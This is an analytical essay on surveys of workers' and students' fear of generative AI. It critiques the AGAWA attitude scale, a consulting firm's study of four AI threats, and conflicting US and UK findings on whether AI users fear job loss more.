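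S6 is used to measure the fear of losing one's unique position as a human, but respondents answer it with a forecast rather than a feeling. For a 21-year-old, "within my lifetime" covers about sixty years. The statement also rests on the assumption that intellect sets humans apart. A student who thinks conscience does could expect AI to become smarter than everyone and still feel just as special.

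Sikorski and colleagues worded all three statements as the absence of a threat so that a higher number would always mean a more positive attitude. The usual alternative is to state the threat plainly and subtract each answer from 8 afterwards. As worded, a frightened student has to disagree with "I am not worried", and someone reading quickly may well tick the wrong end of the scale. On S6, a student who considers generative AI an overrated toy will agree that it won't surpass humans, and that answer counts as a favourable attitude towards it.

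### Why the statements about threat dropped out

Sikorski and colleagues used principal component analysis to find out which statements belonged together. This method computes the weighted sum of the answers that reproduces as much of their variation as possible. It resembles factor analysis but doesn't assume that anything unobserved lies behind the answers. S1, S2, S4 and S7 had loadings between 0.769 and 0.796 on the main component. S3, S5 and S6 formed a separate group, with loadings of 0.634, 0.732 and 0.704.

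Cronbach's alpha for the three statements was below 0.5, even though those loadings look respectable. An alpha of 0.5 for three items implies an average correlation of 0.25, so the average here was lower. Two statements that correlate at 0.25 share only about 6 percent of their variation. The four statements the researchers kept had an alpha of 0.804, which implies an average correlation of 0.51.

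Statements can have high loadings and a low alpha because a component is partly made of the statements that load on it. If each pair of three statements correlates at r, each statement has a loading of √((1 + 2r) / 3) on their shared component, which is 0.71 when r is 0.25. Even three unrelated statements would each correlate at 0.58 with their sum. Loadings of around 0.7 are therefore to be expected from three weakly related statements.

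The answers were probably weakly related because the statements are about different things. The future physiotherapist would agree with S3, disagree with S5 and could go either way on S6. Some respondents may also have misread the negative statements, which would have weakened the correlations further. But that can't be the whole explanation, because S7 is also negative and it fitted well with S1, S2 and S4.

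The three statements also didn't fit with the rest, probably because usefulness and threat aren't opposites. A student impressed by generative AI may expect both, while one who thinks it is a fad will expect neither, so a single score can't describe either student.

Dropping S3, S5 and S6 was therefore right for a scale of attitudes, but it left AGAWA without statements about the two fears that, as the researchers had pointed out, TAM and UTAUT don't measure directly. Three of the four remaining statements are about the usefulness of AI, which both models already cover, and only the moral objection in S7 is new. The researchers asked nine experts whether each of the four statements concerned attitudes towards generative AI as a colleague. At least seven said yes to each, while no more than five said yes to any of four decoys, such as a statement that AI will let almost anyone become an artist.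 The experts did not rate the statements about threat.

A low alpha is a reason not to average three statements, but researchers can still analyse each one separately. S3 alone would be more useful than the whole of AGAWA for testing whether more fearful people use AI less. Sikorski and colleagues report the link with frequency of use only for AGAWA, but they have published the students' answers, so anyone can calculate it for S3, S5 and S6. With 296 students, a correlation would have to be about 0.11 or larger to be distinguishable from chance.

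### Unease, belief in uniqueness and use

The students averaged 4.30 on AGAWA, slightly more favourable than the midpoint. They also filled in three scales that psychologists wrote for robots, with "robot" replaced by "artificial intelligence" by Sikorski and colleagues. Two come from the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale and measure fear of interacting with AI and fear of AI with human traits such as emotions. The researchers removed an item about feeling nervous "just standing in front of a robot", which makes little sense for software. The third, the uniqueness scale by Giger and colleagues, measures a belief rather than a fear.

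| | Attitude (AGAWA) | Fear of interacting with AI | Fear of humanlike AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of interacting with AI | −0.562 | | |
| Fear of humanlike AI | −0.435 | 0.661 | |
| Belief in human uniqueness | −0.225 | 0.495 | 0.500 |
| Frequency of use | 0.568 | | |

The last correlation is 0.568 in the paper's text but −0.568 in its table. The positive figure is almost certainly correct, because the researchers had predicted that students with better attitudes would use generative AI more often, and they reported that the prediction was confirmed. The minus sign was probably copied by mistake from the rows above it.

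Belief in human uniqueness has the weakest link with attitude, and even this link seems to come from its overlap with unease. The published correlations are enough to calculate a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two measures among people who have the same score on another. For belief and attitude, with fear of interacting with AI held constant, it is

(−0.225 + 0.562 × 0.495) / √((1 − 0.562²)(1 − 0.495²)) = 0.07

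Among students who were equally uneasy about dealing with AI, those who believed more strongly in human uniqueness were no more negative about AI as a colleague. The coefficient of 0.07 is slightly positive, but well within what chance could produce. Holding belief in human uniqueness constant instead hardly changes the link between unease and attitude, which stays at −0.53.

Belief in human uniqueness may cause the unease, in which case holding the unease constant hides part of the belief's effect. Sikorski and colleagues favour a similar explanation, that people who see the boundary between humans and machines as sacred react badly when AI seems to cross it. The data can't rule this out. But the researchers also conclude that the belief lowers students' willingness to use generative AI. This conclusion is too strong, because they compared the belief with AGAWA and not with how often students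 use the tools.

The correlation of 0.568 between attitude and use is less informative than it looks. The question about frequency covers all use of generative AI, so a student who uses ChatGPT every day only to write private messages gets the top score. A student who uses AI daily has also presumably found it helpful, so she can easily agree with the statement that it will support her in her work (S4).

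### A fit test that belongs to a different model

Sikorski and colleagues also cite a confirmatory factor analysis in support of the four-statement scale. This analysis produces a chi-square, which grows with the gap between the correlations in the data and those that the model implies. The point at which a chi-square is too large depends on the degrees of freedom, which are the number of variances and covariances in the data minus the number of quantities that the model estimates. Four statements have ten variances and covariances (four plus six), and a one-factor model estimates eight quantities (four loadings and four error variances), which leaves 2 degrees of freedom.

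The reported chi-square of 38.1 and p-value of .004 imply about 18 degrees of freedom. With 2 degrees of freedom, the p-value would be about five in a billion, and the model would fit very poorly. The reported RMSEA, an index of misfit for which the researchers accept values below 0.08, also implies 18. It is √((38.1 − df) / (df × 296)), where df is the degrees of freedom. With 18 the result is 0.061, as reported, and with 2 it is 0.25.

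The figures must therefore describe a larger model, probably one of all eight statements, which have 36 variances and covariances. The model could have one factor for S1, S2, S4 and S7, another for S3, S5 and S6, and S8 by itself, with all three allowed to correlate. It would then estimate 18 quantities and have exactly 18 degrees of freedom. Other models also have 18 degrees of freedom, so this is a guess. If it is correct, the good fit supports the decision to separate threat from usefulness, but it isn't a test of AGAWA alone. In any case, the researchers ran the analysis on the same 296 students whose answers had produced the grouping, which makes a good fit easier to get.

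### What students can show about workers

Fear of AI can affect which occupation a student enters. Sikorski and colleagues cite studies in which medical students avoid specialities they expect AI to take over, such as radiology. A survey of workers would miss these people, because they end up in a different occupation.

Researchers can't learn much from students about what happens to people who already have an occupation, though. Most students have not seen an employer replace a colleague with software, and few have had time to become attached to a skill the way the translator did. Each student may also imagine a different job when asked about their "future job."

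*Adoption Attitudes toward Generative AI in the Game Development Industry* (Sikorski, Matulewski and Czerwonka, 2026) mentions a 2024 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which computer science students feared competition from generative AI more than professional developers did. The pattern appears to be different in the games industry, where the paper's own survey of 175 students and professionals found the most negative attitudes among professionals with little experience, who were more negative than the students. People with about five years or more in the industry had positive attitudes.

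This suggests that students' attitudes are a poor guide to those of junior staff, who may have the most to lose. It doesn't show that individual game developers come to like AI after five years, because the people who hated it most may have left by then.

### Four threats in a consulting firm

In *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026), Reich, Wolfe and colleagues analyse answers from 2,257 employees of one organisation about four ways in which AI might threaten them and about their own use of AI tools. In a companion paper, *Safety First* (2026), they describe the organisation as a global consulting firm but do not name it. All eligible employees received an email invitation and reminders to complete a questionnaire that took about 25 minutes.

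Most of the researchers have worked for companies that sell information technology. Aaron Reich is chief technology and innovation officer at Avanade, an IT consultancy founded by Accenture and Microsoft, and Matt Price leads its work on AI governance. Diana Wolfe is a vice president at Kyndryl, an IT services company, and Fergus Kidd works for FieldPal.ai. *Revisiting UTAUT for the Age of AI* (Wolfe, Price and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same survey, gives an Avanade correspondence address for Wolfe and lists Kidd as Avanade's head of engineering. The other two researchers are doctoral candidates. Consultancies earn money by helping clients adopt AI, so these researchers have a professional interest in what makes employees reluctant to use it. But they also warn employers that AI may increase workloads.

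The four threats come from a model by Mirbabaie et al., in *The rise of artificial intelligence*, who surveyed 303 people, about two thirds of them in the United Kingdom, to find out what makes workers feel that AI endangers their identity. Reich and colleagues define the threats as follows:

- Changes in work: AI brings more tasks and responsibilities.
- Loss of control: employees have less say over how they organise and carry out their work.
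- Loss of skills: AI devalues what they know and can do.
- Loss of status: AI endangers their professional identity and their standing in the organisation.

None of these is the fear of job replacement or the fear of losing human distinctiveness. The original model also included a threat to job security, but Reich and colleagues left it out, along with loss of autonomy. Loss of status is a threat to occupational identity, since it concerns a person's standing among colleagues and not the standing of humans.

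Some evidence suggests that occupational identity threat differs from job insecurity. When Mirbabaie et al. used all six threats together to predict how far people felt that AI endangered their identity, loss of status had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.55. The coefficient for threat to job security was 0.11 and could be due to chance. But one of their statements on loss of status says that AI will reduce the respondent's competences, which sounds more like loss of skills. The coefficient for loss of status may be so large partly because the status and identity statements describe much the same experience.

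"Changes in work" is a misleading name for a threat. A consultant who was promoted and given responsibility for an AI project would score high on it but might be delighted. The translator would probably score low, because AI has transformed her working day without adding to her duties.

On the five-point scale, the weighted averages across job levels are about 3.2 for changes in work, 2.7 for loss of skills, 2.3 for loss of control and 2.2 for loss of status. On average, employees agreed slightly that AI brings more work and leaned towards disagreeing that it takes away their skills, control or status. Senior people felt least threatened. Directors averaged 1.84 on loss of status, compared with 2.31 for analysts.

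### Threat and use among the firm's employees

The survey asked, "Do you use AI tools in your workflow?", and 56 percent said yes. This question measures adoption of any kind of AI, not just generative AI. Users then reported how often they used the tools, from 0 (on rare occasions) to 5 (multiple times a day), and how long ago they had started, from less than a month to over two years. Reich and colleagues call the time since starting "duration" and count it as part of the depth of use. But it measures how early someone adopted AI, and a person who started two years ago may use it for five minutes a week.

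They ran one regression for each of the three outcomes. Each regression included all four threats and four characteristics of the employee's job: autonomy, the variety of skills it requires, how much it matters to others, and how much feedback it provides. The result for loss of status, for example, compares employees who differ in that threat but are alike in the other three and in the four job characteristics.

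| Threat | Adoption (odds ratio) | Frequency of use (coefficient) | Time since starting (coefficient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in work | 0.98 (p = .686) | 0.06 (p = .049) | 0.17 (p < .001) |
| Loss of control | 1.12 (p = .044) | −0.06 (p = .090) | 0.00 (p = .987) |
| Loss of skills | 1.04 (p = .553) | 0.00 (p = .974) | −0.02 (p = .672) |
| Loss of status | 0.90 (p = .089) | −0.06 (p = .142) | −0.09 (p = .062) |

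An odds ratio shows how the odds of using AI change when a threat score rises by one unit. Judging by the standard errors, one unit here is one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average employee and one who feels more threatened than five out of six colleagues. A 56 percent chance of using AI is odds of 1.26 to 1. Multiplying by 1.12 gives 1.41 to 1, or a chance of about 58 percent, so employees who felt that AI reduced their control were slightly more likely to use it. For loss of status, the chance falls to about 53 percent. Both changes are smaller than the one for skill variety, where an odds ratio of 1.37 raises the chance to about 63 percent.

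The table contains twelve tests. If the threats were unrelated to use and the tests were independent, at least one test would still be significant at the .05 level about 46 percent of the time. Only the link between changes in work and time since starting to use AI remains significant at a threshold corrected for the number of tests (.05 / 12, or about .004). Employees who had used AI for longer said more often that it had added to their tasks and responsibilities. This is weak evidence that a threat encourages people to use AI, because long-standing users have had more time to see their work change.

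Loss of skills, probably the translator's main complaint, was unrelated to all three outcomes. Loss of status had a negative coefficient each time, and Reich and colleagues describe its relationship with the depth of use as consistently negative. They also acknowledge that it isn't statistically significant, which is the better summary. The results for frequency and time since starting come from the same users, so their agreement adds little evidence. For adoption, the confidence interval runs from 0.79 to 1.02, which is compatible with a noticeable drop in adoption or with none.

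Seniority might also explain part of the pattern for loss of status. According to Wolfe and colleagues, 70 percent of directors used AI, compared with 50 percent of consultants, and directors also felt the least threat to their status. The regressions control for autonomy and skill variety, which tend to rise with seniority, but not for job level itself or the kind of work people do. A programmer, for example, has more use for AI tools than an office manager, regardless of their fears.

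Any effect of threats on frequency of use would have been hard to detect, because users in every group that Wolfe and colleagues examined, by job level, experience or region, averaged between 4.2 and 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. All eight predictors together explained about 3 percent of the variation in frequency and 4 percent of the variation in how long ago people had started using AI.

In *Safety First*, Reich and colleagues examined a different kind of fear in the same employees by measuring psychological safety, the belief that one can ask questions, experiment and make mistakes at work without suffering for it. Each additional point was associated with 30 percent higher odds of using AI, which would raise the chance from 56 to about 62 percent. Among users, psychological safety had no clear link with how often they used AI (p = .13) or how long they had used it (p = .86). This result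 supports treating adoption and intensity of use separately, because people most risk looking foolish in front of colleagues when they first try AI.

Wolfe and colleagues did not put psychological safety and the four threats into the same regression. An employee who is afraid of looking incompetent might both avoid AI and feel that her status is in danger, and separate analyses can't distinguish the two. The survey also included a scale of anxiety about AI, but only the 1,256 employees who already used AI tools received it. The researchers reasoned that people without experience of AI could not judge what it is like to work with. This makes sense for questions about ease of use, but it means that anxiety was not measured among the 1,001 non-users, the people fear is most likely to have kept away from AI.

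## Do workers who use AI fear for their jobs more or less?

The consulting firm's survey could not show whether users of AI are more anxious than non-users, because only users received its anxiety scale. Larger surveys that included both groups have produced conflicting results. In one American survey, workers who use generative AI on the job rate their risk of losing that job to AI higher than other workers do. In another American survey and a British one, people who use AI are much less likely than non-users to call it a threat.

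### Estimates of the risk over two years

For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25,146 Americans in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026. About 7,500 of them used generative AI at work. The researchers asked respondents how likely it was, from 0 to 100 percent, "that you will lose your job due to generative AI" within two years. The researchers call the answers fears, but they are subjective probabilities and don't measure how respondents feel about losing their jobs.

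Users put the chance at 25 percent on average and non-users at 18 percent. In the survey, 37 percent of workers use generative AI on the job, so the average for all workers should be 0.37 × 25 + 0.63 × 18, or 20.6 percent. The reported average was 20 percent. Rounding can account for the difference, since averages of 24.5 and 17.5 would give 20.1.

The comparison between the two groups is less solid than the size of the survey suggests. The December 2024 questionnaire did not include the question, and the next four waves put it only to people who had said they used generative AI at work. Non-users answered it only in March 2026. If the users' 25 percent pools all five waves, it includes answers from as far back as early 2025, while the non-users' 18 percent comes from a single month. The Boston Fed found that worry about losing one's job to AI doubled during 2025, so the older answers probably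 lower the users' average and make the gap look smaller than it was in March 2026. The order of the questions could have the opposite effect, because people who have just said they use AI at work may be thinking about what it can do. Comparing only the March 2026 answers would avoid both problems.

As in SHRM's survey, many workers see almost no risk, which the average doesn't show. Among non-users, 53 percent put the chance below 5 percent. Since the average for all non-users is 18 percent, the other 47 percent must have averaged between 33 and 38 percent. Among users, 40 percent answered below 5 percent, and the rest must have averaged between 38 and 42 percent. Most of the gap between the groups therefore comes from the larger share of users who put the chance at 5 percent or higher.

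Only 10 percent of users put the chance above 50 percent. That leaves half of all users between 5 and 50 percent, and their answers must average at least 26 percent for the overall average to reach 25. Many of them probably answered exactly 50, and the questionnaire had no follow-up question to find out which of them chose 50 because they had no idea.

Fear also rises with intensity of use. Among users of the same gender, race, age, education and broad occupational group, Hartley and colleagues found that ten more hours of AI use a week went with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher. Ten more hours would triple the median user's five hours a week. Makridis (2026), in *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears*, also finds more fear of displacement among frequent users in Gallup's panel of workers. The relationship in Hartley and colleagues' data is weak, although they call it strong. It is far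 too consistent to be chance, but the published test statistic, with about 6,000 users answering, implies a correlation of only about 0.12, so hours of use would hardly help predict a person's estimate.

### What the more fearful users do with AI

Hartley and colleagues also divided users at the median estimate and compared the tasks each half used AI for. Respondents could tick as many of 35 options as they liked.

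| Task | Users who see more risk | Users who see less risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| Programming | 16.9% | 12.8% |
| Mathematics | 14.3% | 10.1% |
| Speaking | 13.4% | 8.7% |
| Equipment maintenance | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Critical thinking | 22.6% | 23.9% |
| Learning strategies | 17.3% | 21.3% |
| Writing | 33.9% | 48.5% |

One suggestion is that people who use AI as a drafting aid see it speed up their work, while people who watch it write code or design a system see it do the central part of their job. The difference is by far the largest for writing, at 14.6 points, compared with 4.1 for programming.

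But writing is central to some jobs. The translator would tick the box associated with low fear even though the drafts changed her job. Marketing agents and lawyers are both among the occupations that use AI most for writing, yet the marketing agents who use it put their risk at 38 percent and the lawyers who use it put theirs at 11 percent. The survey included only 14 marketing agents and 69 lawyers, so these figures are rough, but a gap that wide suggests that the same task can mean very different things in different occupations.

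Careless respondents could also produce part of the pattern. Someone who ticks boxes at random picks rare tasks too often and common ones too seldom, and a random number between 0 and 100 will usually be above the median estimate. The half with higher estimates would then seem to use AI more for unusual tasks such as equipment maintenance and less for writing, as in the table. But carelessness can't explain the whole difference. Even if no careless respondent ticked writing, 30 percent of the high-estimate half would have to be careless to lower the share who use AI for writing from 48.5 to 33.9 percent, and the survey had several attention checks.

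### Fears and job losses so far

Hartley and colleagues compare the 20 percent with two figures for job loss from any cause. In 2024, American workers surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put their chance of losing their job within a year at 13 percent, on average. The actual one-year rate, from a government survey of households, was 16 percent.

The 13 and 16 percent figures cover one year, while the AI question covers two. The paper nevertheless calls the actual rate a two-year rate in its conclusion, and reports that workers' estimates for AI slightly exceed it. If the risk were the same and independent each year, 13 percent would become 24 percent over two years (1 − 0.87²), and 16 percent would become 29 percent (1 − 0.84²). The true two-year figures are somewhat lower, because some people lose jobs repeatedly. Still, the 20 percent for AI is probably below the two-year risk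 from all causes.

The estimate is still very high for a single cause. Taken literally, it means workers expect AI to eliminate, within two years, almost as many jobs as people now lose for all reasons combined. The wording probably explains some of this, since Hartley's question specifies AI as the cause and the New York Fed's doesn't include a cause.

To test whether the fears are coming true, Hartley and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, comparing how occupations with high and low AI exposure changed after the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. If AI destroys jobs, job postings should have fallen more, and workers should have lost their jobs more often, in the highly exposed occupations. The researchers measured exposure with a score from Eloundou et al. (2024), which estimates how much of an occupation's work a language model could do in half the time or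 less. They then used their own survey to convert the score into predicted AI adoption.

A ten-point higher rate of predicted adoption was associated with 2.7 percent fewer job postings and a 0.14-point higher monthly rate of moving from work into unemployment, from a base of about 1.1 percent. Both changes are in the direction workers fear, but chance could explain either. The rate at which people left the labour force altogether barely differed.

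The paper concludes that the fears "are not borne out", which is too strong. The data on postings end in February 2025, before Hartley and colleagues had asked anyone about job loss, and the data on separations end in late 2025. A worker who said in March 2026 that AI might take her job within two years was talking about the period up to March 2028. The design also can't test the average fear of 20 percent, because it compares occupations with each other, so job losses that hit all occupations equally would cancel out.

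The study can test for differences between occupations, but its estimates are too imprecise to contradict the workers. Workers in the more exposed half of occupations put their risk of losing their job within 24 months at 21 percent, compared with 16 percent in the less exposed half. That five-point gap is about 0.21 points a month. Ten points of predicted adoption correspond to a difference of about 0.3 on the exposure score, which runs from 0 to 1. If the two halves differ by roughly that much, the workers' estimates imply a rise of 0.21 points, compared with the measured 0.14. The researchers could rule out only rises above 0.37, so the data are about as compatible with the workers' forecast as with no effect. Hartley and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether workers are misreading their experience or correctly forecasting losses still to come.

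One version of the test did find a fall in job postings. It replaced the theoretical exposure score with one from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, which takes into account the tasks people actually use Claude for. With this score, predicted adoption that was ten points higher went with an 11 percent fall in postings. Chance would produce an effect this large less than 1 percent of the time. Hartley and colleagues distrust the score here because struggling firms may push their staff to use AI to save money, in which case heavy use would be a sign of falling demand rather than its cause.

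This objection is reasonable, but the theoretical score has the opposite weakness. According to Anthropic, it treats 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, and 90 percent in office and administrative work, as open to language models. Office workers in Hartley and colleagues' survey used AI less than their exposure would predict, so a test that counts them as nearly as affected as programmers will tend to dilute any effect. Even with Anthropic's score, job separations did not clearly rise, so the result may mean that firms stopped hiring without dismissing anyone. A worker with a job would experience that quite differently from a graduate looking for one.

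Other data from 2026 are similarly mixed. In *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, Liu and Webber (2026) combined the same company's job-posting data with a Census Bureau survey of businesses. They found no reduction in postings in industries or firms that had adopted more AI, but they looked at total postings, so they could have missed losses in particular occupations. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that employment is flat or rising in occupations where AI mostly complements workers, particularly among experienced workers. It reports changes separately for people aged 22 to 25, which an average over all ages would hide, but describes its results as patterns that can't establish how much of the change AI caused.

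### Threat or opportunity

In the surveys where AI users worry less, respondents were not asked for a percentage. From 13 to 20 August 2025, the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank in Washington, interviewed 1,512 American adults who were employed or looking for work (*The American Worker Project 2025 Topline*, 2025). Respondents chose between statements calling AI an opportunity, a threat or roughly neutral, once for their own career and once for American workers in general.

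| Answer | Own career | Jobs in general |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 24% | 42% |
| Neutral or no impact | 38% | 24% |
| Opportunity | 31% | 28% |
| Unsure | 7% | 6% |

Economic Innovation Group's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* reports that non-users were 18 percentage points more likely than users to see AI as a threat to their own career, and 31 points more likely to see it as a threat to jobs in general. Since a third of respondents did not use AI tools, these gaps imply that about 36 percent of non-users and 18 percent of users saw a threat to their own career, while about 63 percent of non-users and 32 percent of users saw one to jobs in general.

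AI use was the strongest single predictor of both answers, but a group of pessimistic beliefs together predicted more. Workers who thought that America no longer values hard work, that good jobs are hard to find, or that their own career had disappointed them were 9 to 15 points more likely to feel personally threatened. Such beliefs accounted for 45 percent of concern about one's own career, AI use for 38 percent, and characteristics such as income for 17 percent. These figures add up to 100, so they must be shares of the concern that the statistical model could explain, which may be less than half of the total.

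The link with general pessimism suggests that the "threat or opportunity" question partly measures a person's mood about work. Someone who is bitter about a stalled career may well choose "threat" for AI, as they would have for immigration or a new manager. People in that mood may also be less inclined to try new software, which would make non-users look more threatened for reasons that have little to do with AI.

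The contrast is starker in Britain, where a YouGov survey of 1,061 people in March 2025, led by the political scientist Florian Stoeckel, found that 49 percent of non-users saw generative AI as a threat to their job security and 17 percent as an opportunity. Among frequent users, 18 percent saw a threat and 50 percent an opportunity. The University of Exeter's *Research shows stark social divides in AI use in the workplace* describes use as the strongest factor linked to people's views. A German survey by the same team found a similar pattern in many respects, according to the university's *Research shows social divides in how Germans use and perceive Generative AI*.

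### What Claude users mentioned

A much larger survey supports the idea that AI use and fear go together, although it can't compare users with non-users. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) is based on 80,508 Claude users' answers to open questions about their hopes and fears for AI. About a fifth voiced concern about economic displacement. Anthropic used Claude to infer each person's occupation from their answers where possible, and to mark those who said AI was already replacing their role or was likely to soon.

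People in occupations where Claude does more of the tasks were more likely to describe a threat to their jobs. Each 10-point increase in this exposure was associated with a 1.3-point increase in perceived threat. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned the threat three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. Concern was also much higher among early-career workers than among senior workers, though Anthropic could infer career stage for only about half of the respondents.

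Every respondent was a Claude user with a personal account who chose to take part, so the survey has no non-users for comparison and leaves out people who use Claude only through an employer's account. Respondents didn't have to say whether they feared for their job, so the fifth who raised displacement can't be compared with the 10 percent in the Boston Fed's survey or the 25 percent average in Hartley's. Someone who didn't mention it may be unworried, or may have talked about something else. Classifier errors add noise. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how people see its product, recommends confirming the findings with surveys that ask directly.

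Anthropic rated how much faster or slower AI had made each person's work. People it had slowed down mentioned a threat to their job more often than those it had barely affected. The slowed-down group included artists and writers who found AI too rigid to help them but feared that other people's use of it would leave them less work. Among people whose work had sped up, mentions of a threat rose steadily with the speedup, and those who gained the most speed were the most worried of all. A bookkeeper who can finish a two-hour job in fifteen minutes with new software may be delighted with it and still wonder what her employer will do with the time she saved.

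The Boston Fed's survey seems to show the opposite pattern. Bracha and colleagues asked workers who had interacted with AI whether it had made them feel more productive, then estimated the chance of worry for each answer, controlling for income, industry, age and education. The chance was 6.4 percent among those who strongly disagreed, 21.2 percent among those who were neutral and 6.1 percent among those who strongly agreed. The researchers think the neutral group had started using AI without gaining from it and feared falling behind. This group was also the most likely to report unmanageable new expectations at work.

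The two results conflict less than they appear to. Almost half of the Boston Fed's sample strongly disagreed that AI had made them more productive, and these people had handed over hardly any tasks to it. Few of Anthropic's respondents would resemble them. The surveys disagree about people with big productivity gains, who are calm in the Boston Fed's results and worried in Anthropic's. But only 6 percent of the Boston Fed's sample strongly agreed that AI had made them more productive. That is at most about 80 of the 1,300 people surveyed, and a 6.1 percent chance of worry in that group corresponds to five people or fewer. Anthropic's much larger sample is better evidence about people with big gains, though the Boston Fed did ask them directly whether they were worried.

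### How one worker can give both answers

The most promising explanation for why the surveys disagree is that they use different types of question. When workers estimate the percentage chance that they will lose their jobs, they consider only the bad outcome. When they say whether AI is a threat or an opportunity, they weigh the bad outcome against a good one, and experience with AI can make both seem more likely.

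Suppose a paralegal who has never used generative AI thinks there is a 10 percent chance that she will lose her job to it within two years and a 10 percent chance that it will bring her better-paid work. She expects that losing the job would cost her $20,000 and that the better work would be worth $10,000. After a year of using AI, she has seen it summarize contracts well and has become the person her colleagues ask for help with it, so both outcomes now seem more likely to her.

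| | Before using AI | After a year of use |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing the job to AI | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of better-paid work through AI | 10% | 50% |
| Expected loss | 10% × $20,000 = $2,000 | 20% × $20,000 = $4,000 |
| Expected gain | 10% × $10,000 = $1,000 | 50% × $10,000 = $5,000 |
| Balance | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Answer to a question about the chance of job loss | 10% | 20% |
| Answer to "threat or opportunity" | Threat | Opportunity |

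Hartley and colleagues would record that her fear has doubled, while the Economic Innovation Group would record that she no longer sees AI as a threat. Both would be right, because they asked different questions. If losing the job would cost her $40,000, perhaps because she has no savings, the balance after a year would be −$3,000 and she would still answer "threat". This may be one reason low-income workers choose "threat" more often, even at the same estimated risk.

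The published averages are compatible in the same way. Suppose the 49 percent of non-users who see a threat put their risk of losing their jobs to AI at 30 percent, and the other 51 percent put theirs at 6 percent. The non-users' average is then about 18 percent. Among frequent users, suppose the 18 percent who see a threat put their risk at 50 percent, the 50 percent who see an opportunity put it at 20 percent, and the remaining 32 percent put it at 18 percent. Their average is then about 25 percent. The risk estimates within each group are invented, and the important assumption is that people who call AI an opportunity still see a 20 percent chance of losing their jobs to it. A survey could check this by asking the same people both questions.

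There is some evidence that many workers see generative AI as both an opportunity and a threat. When Stoeckel's team surveyed more than 11,000 adults in eight European countries, about a third saw it as an opportunity for their job, a third as a threat and a third as both, according to the University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security*. If a survey doesn't offer "both" as an answer, people in the last third have to pick one side or another answer that doesn't describe them.

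*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public employees in several countries, measured both optimism about AI and worry about jobs in one sample. Among AI users, 75 percent were optimistic about AI in their field, compared with fewer than 40 percent of non-users. Concern about job security was only slightly higher among non-users. This is what one would expect if using AI makes people more hopeful without making them feel much safer in their jobs. The type of question can't be the entire explanation, because a plain question about job security still produced a slight difference in the opposite direction from Hartley's.

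### One's own job and everyone else's

Hartley and colleagues asked only about the respondent's own job when they compared users with non-users. The Economic Innovation Group asked both a personal and a general question, and users were less worried on both. The wording therefore can't explain why the surveys point in opposite directions, but it does affect the gap between users and non-users, which was 18 points on the personal question and 31 on the general one.

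Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, found a similar difference in older data. He reanalysed the answers of 5,145 workers to a December 2022 Pew survey, which asked whether AI would have a major impact on workers in general and on them personally over the next twenty years. About 71 percent expected a major impact on workers in general, and 40 percent expected one on themselves. Ford reasoned that experience with AI could close this gap by making the danger concrete, widen it by showing people what AI can't do, or leave it unchanged if people always think that trouble happens to others.

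The gap between the impact people expected on workers in general and on themselves was smaller among heavy users. Among light users, those who expected a major impact on workers in general were 41 points more likely to expect one on themselves than those who did not. Among heavy users, the difference was 51 points. Ford found no similar difference between heavy and light users in how many expected a major impact on workers in general.

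This fits the idea that users apply general warnings to their own jobs more readily. But it is weak evidence about fear, because Pew asked about "impact", and a heavy user may expect the impact to be good. It is even weaker evidence about generative AI, because ChatGPT had been available for about two weeks when Pew ran the survey. Since 35 percent of the sample counted as heavy users of AI, most of them must have had other kinds of AI in mind.

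In Ipsos' 2026 survey for Groundwork Collaborative, people's answers about their own jobs differed by education, which a survey that asked only about the economy would miss. On the general question, only 30 percent expected AI to improve working life by taking over repetitive tasks, and Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that pessimism was consistent across education and income groups. On the question about their own jobs, 46 percent of workers with a college degree expected AI to help with some tasks and improve their job, compared with 19 percent of those with a high school education.

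### Who counts as a user

The surveys also define AI users differently. Hartley and colleagues compare people who use generative AI at work with everyone else who has heard of it, including those who use it only at home. The Economic Innovation Group counts anyone who uses AI tools at work or in private life as a user. In its survey, 64 percent used AI for something, but only 36 percent used it for their job. The 28 percent who used it only outside their job count as users in that survey but would be non-users in Hartley and colleagues' study.

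Counting people who use AI only privately as non-users could shrink the gap between users and non-users considerably. For example, a hospital porter who plans holidays with ChatGPT but doesn't think it could do his job is an unthreatened user in the Economic Innovation Group's survey and an unthreatened non-user in Hartley's. If only 10 percent of such private users felt threatened, about 24 percent of people who use AI at work would have to feel threatened to give the 18 percent found for all users. Private users and non-users together would also average about 24 percent, so the gap would disappear, though it would reverse only if private users felt even less threatened. The Economic Innovation Group's data could settle this, since it asked about work and private use separately.

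### Occupation, education and who was asked

Workers who use AI might seem calmer only because people in secure jobs use it more. In the British survey, professionals and managers were the most likely to use AI at work, and 24 percent of them saw it as a threat, compared with 39 percent of workers in administrative, sales and service jobs and 35 percent in manual ones. But these differences explain less than half of the 31-point gap between frequent users and non-users. Even if every frequent user were a professional or manager and every non-user worked in administration, sales or service, occupation would account for only 15 points. Finer job categories might explain more.

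The same calculation limits how much of the gap between users and non-users occupation can explain in Hartley's survey. Workers in more exposed occupations rated their risk only 5 points higher than those in less exposed ones, while users rated theirs 7 points higher than non-users. The researchers adjusted for occupation and education when they analyzed hours of use, but not when they compared users with non-users. Some of the 7-point gap is surely due to people who don't use AI because their work has no use for it, and who feel safe for the same reason.

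Education explains even less. A degree made no difference to whether British respondents saw AI as a threat or an opportunity, and the Economic Innovation Group found no clear difference by education on its general question. Better-educated people use AI more in all of these surveys, so education would have to be strongly related to fear to explain a difference between users and non-users in either direction.

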